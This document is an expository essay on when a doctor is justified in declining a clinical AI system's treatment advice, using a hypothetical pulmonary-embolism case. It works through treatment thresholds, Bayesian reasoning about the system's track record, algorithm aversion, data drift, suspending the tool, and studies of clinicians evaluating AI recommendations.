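Trial evidence applies to a patient only to the extent that the patient resembles the people in the trial. The case for anticoagulants goes back to 1960, when researchers randomly assigned 35 patients with pulmonary embolism to treatment or no treatment. Five of the untreated patients died and none of the treated ones did. Doctors then had no CT scanners to find clots in the smallest branches of the lung, so the result shows that treatment matters for clots serious enough to notice without a scan. Later observational studies also found more deaths among untreated patients,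 but confounding by indication weakens that evidence.

The current placebo-controlled trial of monitoring may not settle Dr. Parker's case either. According to Power, a website that lists clinical trials, the trial excludes people with a high risk of bleeding or severe kidney problems. Its results will therefore not include the patients with the most to gain from avoiding the drug.

In the meantime, doctors have expert opinion. *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism*, a 2026 review, accepts monitoring for selected low-risk patients who have a high risk of bleeding and no clot in the upper leg veins. This supports Dr. Parker if she can show that her patient fits that description. But PE-TER's developers probably had access to the same guidelines and trials, so citing them adds little to what the system already had. Her better argument is that the evidence behind the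 advice comes from patients unlike hers.

Examination findings are more likely to be new to the system. Pozzi and colleagues point out that Dr. Parker can see the patient's physical state, which PE-TER cannot. Black stools suggest bleeding in the stomach or upper intestine, and if a blood test confirms it, Dr. Parker may have an absolute contraindication. The patient looking well is weaker evidence, because it concerns the danger from the clot rather than the drug, and it can mislead. As Craciun and colleagues explain, blood vessels can tighten and keep blood pressure normal while the heart pumps less and less blood. Rising blood lactate, confusion or falling urine output can reveal this, so Dr. Parker should check for these signs before she relies on the patient's appearance. Craciun and colleagues add that patients with little heart or lung reserve may deteriorate after even a small clot.

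### What the patient wants

The patient worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Dr. Parker should ask what happened, because the answer could change the decision. If the patient bled heavily on a low dose, that is medical evidence, and PE-TER may not have it if another hospital treated the bleed. If the patient dreads another bleed more than another clot, Dr. Parker should give bleeding more weight when she compares the options. If the patient hears and understands the risks of both courses and refuses the drug, Dr. Parker should not give it.

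If a doctor does not prescribe the full dose because the patient refuses it, that does not mean the system made a mistake. The full dose may still be the treatment most likely to keep the patient alive. The doctor then has to make sure the patient understands what they are refusing. Someone who had trouble with a full dose of warfarin might accept a short course of another drug.

Preferences short of refusal are harder to handle, because the system's advice may already reflect someone else's preferences. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes this problem in diagnosis, where programmers often choose the probability at which a system recommends further tests. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors would prefer that the software report the probability and the doctor set the cut-off with the patient's wishes in mind. They reject a system that applies the patient's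 attitude to risk automatically, because it leaves out the doctor's judgement. Patients in focus groups at two American universities agreed.

The same idea also works for treatment advice. If PE-TER displayed the likely number of clots and bleeds under each option, Dr. Parker and her patient could compare the risks themselves. When it displays only "full dose", they cannot tell whether they disagree with its estimates or with the weight it gives to avoiding a bleed.

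Creel and her co-authors suggest asking patients how they feel about such risks in a short questionnaire before the examination. This may work for a planned scan, but a breathless patient in an emergency department may answer differently than they would a day later. The doctor should therefore put more trust in a preference that the patient can explain and repeat.

### A feeling that something is wrong

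The weakest ground for declining the treatment is an intuition the clinician cannot explain. Pozzi and colleagues defend intuition up to a point. They describe a clinician's "tacit knowledge" as the product of years of practice, and object to philosophers who assume it is inferior to a system's output. An experienced doctor may well notice a patient's colour or breathing before she can put it into words, and a system that works from scans and records would not have that information.

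But the clinician cannot easily tell such a perception from a fear of being blamed. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 physicians written cases of suspected pulmonary embolism. The chance of a clot was always 50 percent, while the harm from treatment was 1, 3 or 10 percent. Fewer physicians chose to treat as the harm grew relative to the benefit, which was appropriate. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret explained their choices better than a model of calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them beforehand when treatment was worthwhile.

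This evidence comes from a small group responding to written cases, and about a third of the group were blood and cancer specialists. But it suggests that a doctor's reluctance to prescribe may partly reflect how she would feel if the patient bled because of her order. A death from an untreated clot would be just as bad for the patient, but the doctor might feel less responsible for it.

An intuition is therefore a good reason to look again. Dr. Parker might repeat the blood count, ask about black stools or reread the old notes. If she finds evidence against the treatment, she has a reason she can explain. Otherwise, the feeling might settle a close decision, but it should not outweigh a clear benefit.

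### The treatment threshold

To find out whether a decision is close, a doctor can estimate the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic decision making*, worked it out for patients who may or may not have a disease. Call the benefit of treating someone who has the disease B, and the harm of treating someone who does not H. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is greater than

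1 ÷ (1 + B/H).

The threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent, if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50 percent if benefit and harm are equal.

Doctor and system agree that Dr. Parker's patient has a clot, so this version does not help her much. Djulbegovic and colleagues revised the model in 2018 for cases where the diagnosis is certain. They ask instead how likely a bad outcome, such as another clot, is without treatment. If the drug prevents 80 percent of new clots, the number it prevents is 0.8 times the number that would occur without it. Treatment is worthwhile when this exceeds the extra harm it causes. The threshold is therefore

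(extra harm from treatment × how bad that harm is compared with a clot) ÷ share of clots prevented.

They apply it to a trial of rivaroxaban, a newer anticoagulant tablet, in people who had already taken an anticoagulant for 6 or 12 months. New clots occurred in 7.1 percent of patients on placebo and 1.3 percent on the drug, a reduction of about 81 percent. They put the extra risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8 ÷ 0.81, or 5.9 percent. The risk of a clot on placebo, 7.1 percent, is above this threshold, so the average patient in the trial should take the drug.

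The 4.8 percent seems to include lesser bleeds, because the trial reported major bleeding in only 0.7 percent of the patients on rivaroxaban. Using 0.7 percent instead lowers the threshold to about 0.9 percent. A doctor who compares a clot with a bleed therefore needs to know which bleeds the figure includes.

The threshold also depends on values. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express it as the number of patients a doctor would be willing to treat to prevent one bad outcome. That number depends on how much the doctor and patient mind the side effects.

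### Working the lung clot case

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative, and it counts a new clot and a major bleed as equally bad. Suppose that 3 in 100 untreated patients with a small clot like this one would have another within 90 days, and that the full dose prevents four-fifths of those clots, or 2.4 per 100 patients. In average patients, the full dose also causes 1 extra major bleed per 100, which leaves a net benefit of 1.4. In patients like Dr. Parker's, who are old and have kidney disease and an earlier bleed, it causes 5 extra major bleeds per 100, which leaves a net harm of 2.6.

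PE-TER could thus be right about most patients and wrong about this one. Average patients should take the drug if their risk of another clot is above 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 percent. For patients like Dr. Parker's, the threshold is 5 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25 percent. The assumed risk of 3 percent lies between these two thresholds.

The answer is less secure than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse it.

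| Illustrative assumption | Clots prevented per 100 | Extra major bleeds per 100 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 2.4 | 1 | +1.4 |
| Patient like Dr. Parker's | 2.4 | 5 | −2.6 |
| The same, but half of the bleeds would have happened anyway | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| The same as Dr. Parker's, but with twice the risk of another clot | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Both changes together | 4.8 | 2.5 | +2.3 |

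Both changes are plausible. Published bleeding rates usually count all bleeds in treated patients, including those that would have occurred without the drug, so the 5 percent from R V and colleagues is not the extra risk from the drug. *Characteristics, management, and outcomes of segmental and subsegmental pulmonary embolism* reports major bleeds in 3 of 43 intensive care patients with subsegmental clots, but that rate has the same limitation, and those patients were much sicker than Dr. Parker's.

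The assumed risk of another clot may be too low. *Risk for recurrent venous thromboembolism in patients with subsegmental pulmonary embolism* reported a similar rate, 3.1 percent, in 266 untreated patients. But that study took only low-risk patients, and its researchers first used ultrasound to rule out clots in both legs, then repeated the scan a week later. Dr. Parker's patient has had no such scan. The rate also differed by number of clots, at 2.1 percent for patients with one and 5.7 percent for those with several. The medical journalist John McKenna summarised the results as support for anticoagulants, which is a fair reading for patients with an ordinary risk of bleeding but not for someone whose risk is five times as high.

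Patients' values can also change the result. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot. For them, preventing 2.4 clots is worth as much as preventing 3.2 bleeds, but the drug would cause 5. The full dose would make sense only for a patient who considers a clot more than about twice as bad as a bleed. Some people do, and a few would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. Conversely, a patient with only an average risk of bleeding could reasonably decline the drug if they considered a bleed more than 2.4 times as bad as a clot.

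The calculation also gives a threshold for judging uncertain evidence. If Dr. Parker's only concern about an otherwise average patient is a vague history of "stomach trouble", she can ask whether it could plausibly raise the extra risk of bleeding from 1 percent to more than 2.4 percent. If not, she should follow the advice.

### The system's advice as evidence

The calculation so far doesn't include PE-TER's advice. If a good system still recommends the full dose after taking this patient's data into account, that is some evidence that Dr. Parker's estimates are wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system would give the same advice for patients for whom the full dose is wrong.

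Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that Dr. Parker has considered the bleeding history and estimates a 20 percent chance that the full dose is right. PE-TER's inputs include that history, and it recommends the full dose in 90 percent of cases where it is right and 20 percent where it is wrong. Among 100 such patients, PE-TER recommends the full dose for 18 of the 20 for whom it is right and 16 of the 80 for whom it is wrong. The full dose is therefore right for 18 of the 34 patients who receive the recommendation, so the recommendation raises the chance that it is right from 20 percent to about 53 percent.

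If PE-TER never saw the bleeding history, and that history is what makes the full dose wrong, it will recommend the full dose almost as often for patients who should not have it as for those who should, say 85 percent of the time compared with 90 percent. It then recommends the dose for 68 of the 80 patients who should not have it and 18 of the 20 who should. The chance that the recommendation is right is 18 in 86, or about 21 percent, barely higher than the 20 percent chance Dr. Parker would have given the full dose of being right without it.

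Dr. Parker therefore needs to know whether the system used the history, and the software may be able to help. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish between explaining which inputs matter to a system in general and which mattered for a particular patient. She needs the latter. However, such explanations are often approximations, and Pozzi and colleagues warn that they can give users a false sense of justification.

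A hospital could also check this by entering a made-up patient who has the same clot and began bleeding heavily today. If PE-TER still recommends the full dose, it is not using information about bleeding properly. If its recommendation changes, it is using that information, but the test does not show whether it weighs an old bleed correctly.

The 90 and 20 percent rates are harder to find. Dr. Parker needs them for patients with a small clot and a high risk of bleeding, and a system's average performance does not provide them. Her estimate depends heavily on the 20 percent rate. If PE-TER instead recommended the full dose in 50 percent of the cases where the full dose was wrong, its advice would raise her estimate only to 31 percent. Wrong results in similar earlier cases can show that this rate is high.

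The calculation also assumes that the system adds information the doctor has not already considered. Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctor and system can be independent sources when they rely on different signs. If both rely on the same guideline, their agreement or disagreement is much weaker evidence. If Dr. Parker has already raised her estimate because a guideline favours treatment, she should not raise it again because a system built on that guideline also favours it.

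### High stakes and harm that nobody can undo

Dr. Parker's decision depends on both the 53 percent chance that the full dose is right and how bad each mistake would be. If giving the drug wrongly would do as much damage as withholding it wrongly, the threshold for treating is 50 percent, and she should narrowly prefer the system's advice. If giving it wrongly would be twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67 percent and she should decline. If withholding it wrongly would be twice as bad, the threshold is 33 percent and she should treat.

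High stakes therefore raise the amount of evidence a doctor needs for whichever choice could do more damage, whether that is giving a drug or overriding the system. When PE-TER recommends a more dangerous treatment, she needs less evidence to decline it. For example, Creager cites an analysis of 15 trials of clot-dissolving drugs in which 9.9 percent of patients who received them had severe bleeding and 1.7 percent bled inside the skull. The guideline lists these drugs as harmful for patients with less severe clots, but it says doctors should not delay them for a patient whose circulation is collapsing. A doctor who wanted to withhold them from that patient would need strong evidence of her own.

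It also matters whether the doctor can change course. Dr. Parker can monitor the patient today and still start the drug tomorrow, but if the drug causes a bleed in the brain, she cannot undo it. This favours waiting if the patient is unlikely to die in the meantime. In the study of 266 untreated patients, none of the recurrent clots was fatal, which is reassuring for low-risk patients but not for someone with a weak heart. The decision to treat is also partly reversible, because she can stop heparin after a day instead of continuing treatment for three months.

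Sometimes the doctor should find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. If it falls between them, she should test first, because the result could change her decision. The range between the thresholds narrows when the test is risky or unreliable.

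For Dr. Parker, the obvious test is an ultrasound of the legs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 patients like hers have a leg clot, and that 20 percent of patients with a leg clot would have another lung clot if untreated. Giving the full dose to 100 patients with a leg clot would prevent 16 lung clots and cause 5 bleeds, a net benefit of 11. Scanning 100 patients like hers and treating the 10 with a leg clot would then avoid about one serious event, compared with monitoring everyone. The scan is quick and harmless. An expert's second reading of the lung scan could be just as useful, since the patient may not have a clot at all.

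The delay in treatment has to be short enough to be safe. Creager considers it reasonable to start an anticoagulant before the diagnostic scan when doctors suspect a more serious clot, the scan is delayed and the risk of bleeding is low. Dr. Parker's patient is stable, has a small clot and has bled before, so the case for waiting an hour or two for an ultrasound is stronger.

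## When do a system's past errors justify declining its advice?

Suppose Dr. Parker finds nothing in the patient's record that PE-TER has missed, but she remembers ten earlier patients with a small clot and a history of bleeding, and she believes PE-TER's advice was wrong for three of them. She has evidence that PE-TER is unreliable for such patients, but nothing specific to this patient that counts against its advice.

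Lagioia and Contissa give "wrong results in similar previous cases" as an example of such evidence, but they do not explain how similar the cases must be, how many errors are enough, or how a doctor can know that the results were wrong.

### Which earlier cases count

An earlier case is relevantly similar to the current one if whatever caused the error then is likely to be present now. If PE-TER recommended too much heparin for three patients because it ignores kidney results, those errors matter for every patient with kidney disease, whatever the size of the clot, but matter little for a patient with healthy kidneys.

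A doctor who knows why a system made an error needs few examples of it to justify declining the system's advice. If the hospital's engineers confirm that PE-TER never reads kidney results, one error is enough reason for her to distrust its doses for patients with kidney disease. If nobody knows the cause, she can only look for past patients who resemble the current one, and the number of errors matters much more.

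The earlier errors should also involve the same kind of advice the doctor is declining. A doctor can learn little about a system's dosing advice from its record of finding clots on scans. In the Polish test of Doctorina, a correct diagnosis was only weakly associated with better treatment. Likewise, a system that has misread several scans may still give sound advice about a clot that a radiologist has confirmed.

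### How a doctor knows the advice was wrong

A bad outcome does not prove that the advice was bad. Dr. Parker has better evidence of an error if PE-TER recommended a contraindicated treatment or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. In less obvious cases, she could ask specialists to review the records without telling them what PE-TER recommended or how the patient fared.

The clinician should not count every recommendation she disagreed with as an error by PE-TER. If she is wrong about one patient in ten, she would be counting some of her own mistakes as PE-TER's.

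A system's apparent successes can also mislead. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops the illness than to one who does not; guessing would give 0.5. Wiens and colleagues (2024) found that the first version's AUROC was only 0.47 once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. A hospital that counted every correct alarm as the model's success would have included cases its staff had already recognised.

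### The track record calculation

PE-TER's developers tested it before hospitals used it, so Dr. Parker has evidence about it beyond her own ten patients. She could combine the two by treating the earlier testing, or validation, as a number of cases she has already seen.

Suppose validation suggests that PE-TER's treatment advice is wrong for 5 percent of patients. If the clinician gives the validation the same weight as 100 relevant cases, it counts as 5 errors in 100. Adding the 3 errors among her own 10 patients gives 8 in 110, or 7.3 percent. If she gives it the weight of only 20 cases, it counts as 1 error in 20, and the total is 4 in 30, or 13.3 percent. Both estimates are well below the 30 percent she would get from her own patients alone.

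How much weight a validation study should carry depends on how many of its patients resembled the patient being treated, not on its total size. A study of 5,000 people with lung clots might include only 20 who had a small clot and an earlier bleed.

She also needs to know how often she is wrong herself. Suppose she chooses the wrong treatment for 10 percent of such patients, PE-TER does so for 5 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only PE-TER is wrong in 45, only she is wrong in 95, and both are wrong in 5. Setting aside those 5, they disagree in 140 cases, and PE-TER is wrong in 45 of them, or 32 percent.

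| Evidence about the system | Estimated error rate | System at fault when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Validation alone | 5% | 32% |
| 3 errors in 10, validation worth 100 cases | 7.3% | 41% |
| 3 errors in 10, validation worth 20 cases | 13.3% | 58% |

The system is more likely to be at fault only if its error rate is higher than the doctor's. If its validation is given the weight of 20 cases, 3 errors in 10 are enough to raise the estimate of the system's error rate above the doctor's own 10 percent. If validation is given the weight of 100 cases, it would take 7 errors in 10.

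The figures change if the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both follow the same guideline. If PE-TER is wrong for 5 percent of patients, the doctor is wrong for 10 percent, and both are wrong for 3 percent, then PE-TER alone is wrong for 2 percent and the doctor alone is wrong for 7 percent. PE-TER is then wrong in only 2 of every 9 disagreements, or 22 percent.

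A clinician may sometimes be justified in declining the system's advice even when it is probably right. If PE-TER is wrong in 41 percent of disagreements, it is right in 59 percent, which is below the 67 percent needed when giving the drug wrongly would be twice as bad as withholding it wrongly. The calculation uses average error rates, so she must also consider what she knows about the patient.

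Three errors in ten cases may also be bad luck. If the true error rate is 5 percent, a doctor has about a 1.2 percent chance of seeing at least three errors in ten cases. In a hospital where 100 doctors each treat ten such patients, about one of them would see that many errors even if the system had not changed. A doctor should therefore ask what her colleagues have seen before she relies on her own ten cases.

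### Remembering only the failures

The calculation works only if the ten cases are a fair sample. Suppose Dr. Parker has treated 60 such patients on PE-TER's advice, and the advice was right for 57 of them, but she remembers only the three failures and seven of the successes.

Her full record of PE-TER shows 3 errors in 60 cases, or 5 percent, which matches the validation result. Her estimate should therefore stay at 5 percent however much weight validation carries, and PE-TER should be at fault in 32 percent of disagreements. If validation counts as 20 cases, one of them an error, forgetting 50 successes raises the share she attributes to PE-TER to 58 percent. If she remembers only the three failures, her estimated error rate becomes 4 in 23, or about 17 percent, and she will blame PE-TER for 65 percent of disagreements.

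The mistake is in the sample, so more careful arithmetic would not help. She could instead ask the hospital for a list of all patients from a fixed period who had a small clot and an earlier bleed, and choose the period before she looks at their outcomes.

### Giving up on a system too quickly

In the classic experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost trust in a system that still forecast more accurately than people did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants. In three studies, participants forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

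Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own, and could earn money for accurate forecasts. In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw before choosing. Some saw the model's earlier forecasts next to the true results, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither.

People's forecasts were less accurate than the model's in every study, with 15 to 29 percent more error for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, though in one of the four studies this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

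Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because its forecasts in the first study missed by an average of about 23 percentile points. But people's forecasts missed by about 27, and seeing those errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose a person. Dr. Parker would make the same mistake if she compared PE-TER with a perfect doctor instead of with herself.

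Later research has found that aversion depends on the task. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in a range of estimates and forecasts, and called this "algorithm appreciation". *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies, which had 82,078 participants in total. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they tended to avoid it, and this aversion was stronger than the preference. Most people would probably want the choice of a drug for a frail patient to be tailored to that patient.

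*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, including one that repeated an influential earlier study. Participants were put off more by mistakes that even a beginner could recognise than by equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, they avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had done so. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a general reaction to obvious errors.

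Declining advice can also become a habit. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had people play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm's help. Early errors led participants to use the advice less, and early successes led them to use it more. After rejecting advice once, they were more likely to reject it again, even though they could see what would have happened if they had accepted it. Doctors do not get that information, so the habit may be harder for them to break.

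Clinicians can react the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after the system made an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. However, 10 of the review's 57 studies reported too much trust or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations.

### Trusting a system that the outcomes contradict

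Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

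| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
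| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked, probably because 70 percent of their patients healed. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) wrongly describes the physicians as ignoring evidence that their patients had not healed.

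Following the labels also helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the stated recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who compared those totals would think the labels were right. To see that they were wrong, she would have to compare only the patients who received the drug, 70 percent of whom recovered in each group.

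These results may not apply in a hospital, because the physicians knew only each patient's label and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible under those conditions. But deference is a better explanation for which patients received the drug than for why physicians gave a useless drug a rating of 67.6.

The experiments also did not compare the AI's labels with a human expert's. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with a classification not presented as an AI's. The problem may therefore be trust in labels generally.

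The two sets of experiments are compatible. Dietvorst's participants saw each forecast next to the true answer, so every error was obvious. Vinas's physicians could find the error only by comparing groups of patients. Doctors may therefore overreact to one absurd recommendation and overlook a consistent error that shows up only across many patients. The three errors Dr. Parker remembers are probably the obvious ones, and PE-TER may have made others that she never noticed.

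### When the patients or the software change

Even an accurate record can go out of date because of drift, a decline in a system's performance caused by changes in patients, equipment or medical practice since its training.

Conditions can change quickly, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared hospitals three weeks before their health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after. The number of patients had fallen by 35 percent, but daily alerts had risen by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363.

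The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even a correct alert could have led to the wrong treatment. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that response may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

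Other changes are harder to notice. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, advise clinicians to check whether new types of devices are supplying the system's data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found that changes in how often a hospital ordered two blood tests shifted the data, while an upgrade to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals did not. A doctor is unlikely to guess which changes matter, so the hospital has to measure them.

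A system can also be less accurate for one group of patients from the start. A 5 percent average error rate could mean 3 percent for nine-tenths of patients and 23 percent for the rest. Dr. Parker has good reason to distrust the advice if her patient is in the smaller group, even though the system is accurate on average. But she needs evidence that the system makes more errors for that group, and the group being a minority in the data isn't enough to show this.

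In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC varied from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The model did better where more patients developed sepsis early, and the researchers think it is probably worse at predicting sepsis that begins in hospital. They found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group.

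The new version also did better than the old one at all four sites. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. A doctor who remembers its false alarms therefore needs to know which version her hospital runs now. The version number alone may not be enough, because all four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own past patients.

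An update can make a system's past record out of date, including the parts in its favor. If PE-TER's developers have fixed the fault behind the three errors Dr. Parker saw, those errors give her little reason to decline its advice now. But the 5 percent error rate also came from the old version, and the update may have introduced new faults. She should ask what changed and whether anyone has tested the new version on patients like hers.

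### When the hospital should suspend the tool

When doctors decline bad advice one patient at a time, they protect only the patients whose doctor recognises the problem. Suppose PE-TER gives wrong advice for 30 in 100 patients with an earlier bleed, and doctors catch half of those errors without making any new ones, so 15 patients receive the wrong treatment. If the same doctors working without PE-TER would choose the wrong treatment for only 10 of the 100, the hospital should switch off PE-TER's treatment advice for this group.

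The hospital doesn't have to switch off the whole system. If PE-TER is wrong for 3 in 100 of the other patients and doctors working alone would be wrong for 10, suspending it for everyone would do harm. The hospital can also keep any diagnoses the software makes, provided they are reliable.

The case for suspending the tool completely is strongest when the errors have a common cause but staff cannot tell which patients it affects. If they can tell, a warning or a partial suspension may be enough. Three unrelated errors in 60 cases would not justify a pause, but a single error can if it reveals a missing safety check, as Watson for Oncology's bevacizumab recommendation did.

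One doctor rarely sees enough cases to make this decision, so she needs to report the system errors she sees to people who can combine them with other doctors' reports. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues argue that health systems using AI have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable its alerts quickly. Michigan's decision to pause its alerts was defensible even without proof that they had become less accurate, because nurses cannot respond properly to more alerts than they have time to read.

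A pause can be temporary, and Michigan later used the alerts again. During a pause, a hospital can keep running the software without showing its advice to doctors, as the four health systems in the 2026 study did with Epic's first version after they replaced it. Staff can then check the advice for every patient, including correct advice that they would otherwise have forgotten.

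## How well do clinicians tell wrong advice from right advice?

Dr. Parker can justify declining PE-TER's advice only if she notices that something is wrong with it, and she also has to avoid declining advice that is right. Researchers study both abilities by giving clinicians written or simulated cases with advice whose quality experts have already judged. Results for only one ability mean little, because a clinician could do perfectly on either one by rejecting all advice or accepting all of it.

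### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a right diagnosis with a wrong treatment. In it, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, read short descriptions of patients with major depression and chose an antidepressant for each. The descriptions stated the diagnosis, so only the drug could be wrong. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure further.

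Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Only the drop after incorrect advice was statistically significant. The researchers showed two correct recommendations for every incorrect one, so the small gains and the larger losses nearly cancelled out, and the average with advice was 0.356.

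Clinicians therefore made both kinds of mistake. Every correct recommendation was worth a full point, so an average of 0.384 means they rejected most of the correct recommendations. If they had followed all the advice, including the wrong third, they would have scored 0.667. They also seemed largely unaware of which advice was correct. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 3.65 after correct advice and 3.62 after incorrect advice, and they found the correct advice only slightly more helpful.

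The scores measure agreement with five specialists, and doctors often find the right antidepressant only by trying several, so some low-scoring choices may have been defensible. The clinicians also had no track record to judge by, because the researchers told them each recommendation came from a different model. Dr. Parker has years of experience with PE-TER, although even after seeing outcomes, the physicians in Vinas's experiments failed to learn that the AI's labels were wrong.

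### Changing the advice instead of refusing it

The antidepressant study scored only the drug that clinicians chose, but doctors often accept part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while treating four real sepsis patients on a screen. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician, the system that learned its doses from past records. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what doctors had usually done.

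Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted or rejected all of it, depending on how sure they were of their own plan, and two accepted at least some of it every time. The other twelve "negotiated", following some parts and rejecting or delaying others, which this report calls a partial override. One would have started with fluids and added the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

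Many of the clinicians' reasons for declining the advice concerned evidence the system lacked. Eleven wanted to examine the patient further, for instance by raising the legs to see whether the circulation would respond to more fluid. Others objected to the way the system tended to treat patients, and one compared its dose of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, so the study describes how clinicians decline advice but can't show whether they were right to do so.

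The same limit applies to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers listened to 25 physicians in specialist training as they treated complex sepsis cases with several kinds of AI display. In one case, the system's figures favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A physician disagreed, pointed to the patient's failing kidneys and concluded that she needed a vasopressor. The researchers call this a "justified rejection" because the physician gave a reason, which is a lower standard than a justified override must meet.

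Some participants also abandoned plans for weaker reasons. In four cases, physicians doubted their own plan after the display showed that few earlier doctors had done the same. A plan's rarity is some evidence against it, but an unusual patient may need a treatment that few others received. The displays could also give a doctor a useful idea. For one patient with too much fluid, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI display.

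A third sepsis study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did score the decisions. The researchers first tested a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its choices looked better than the doctors' overall, but it did significantly worse in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. After five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments, the researchers gave complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians.

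Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, and those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3 percent of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did better than the 31.8 percent they would have reached by always following it.

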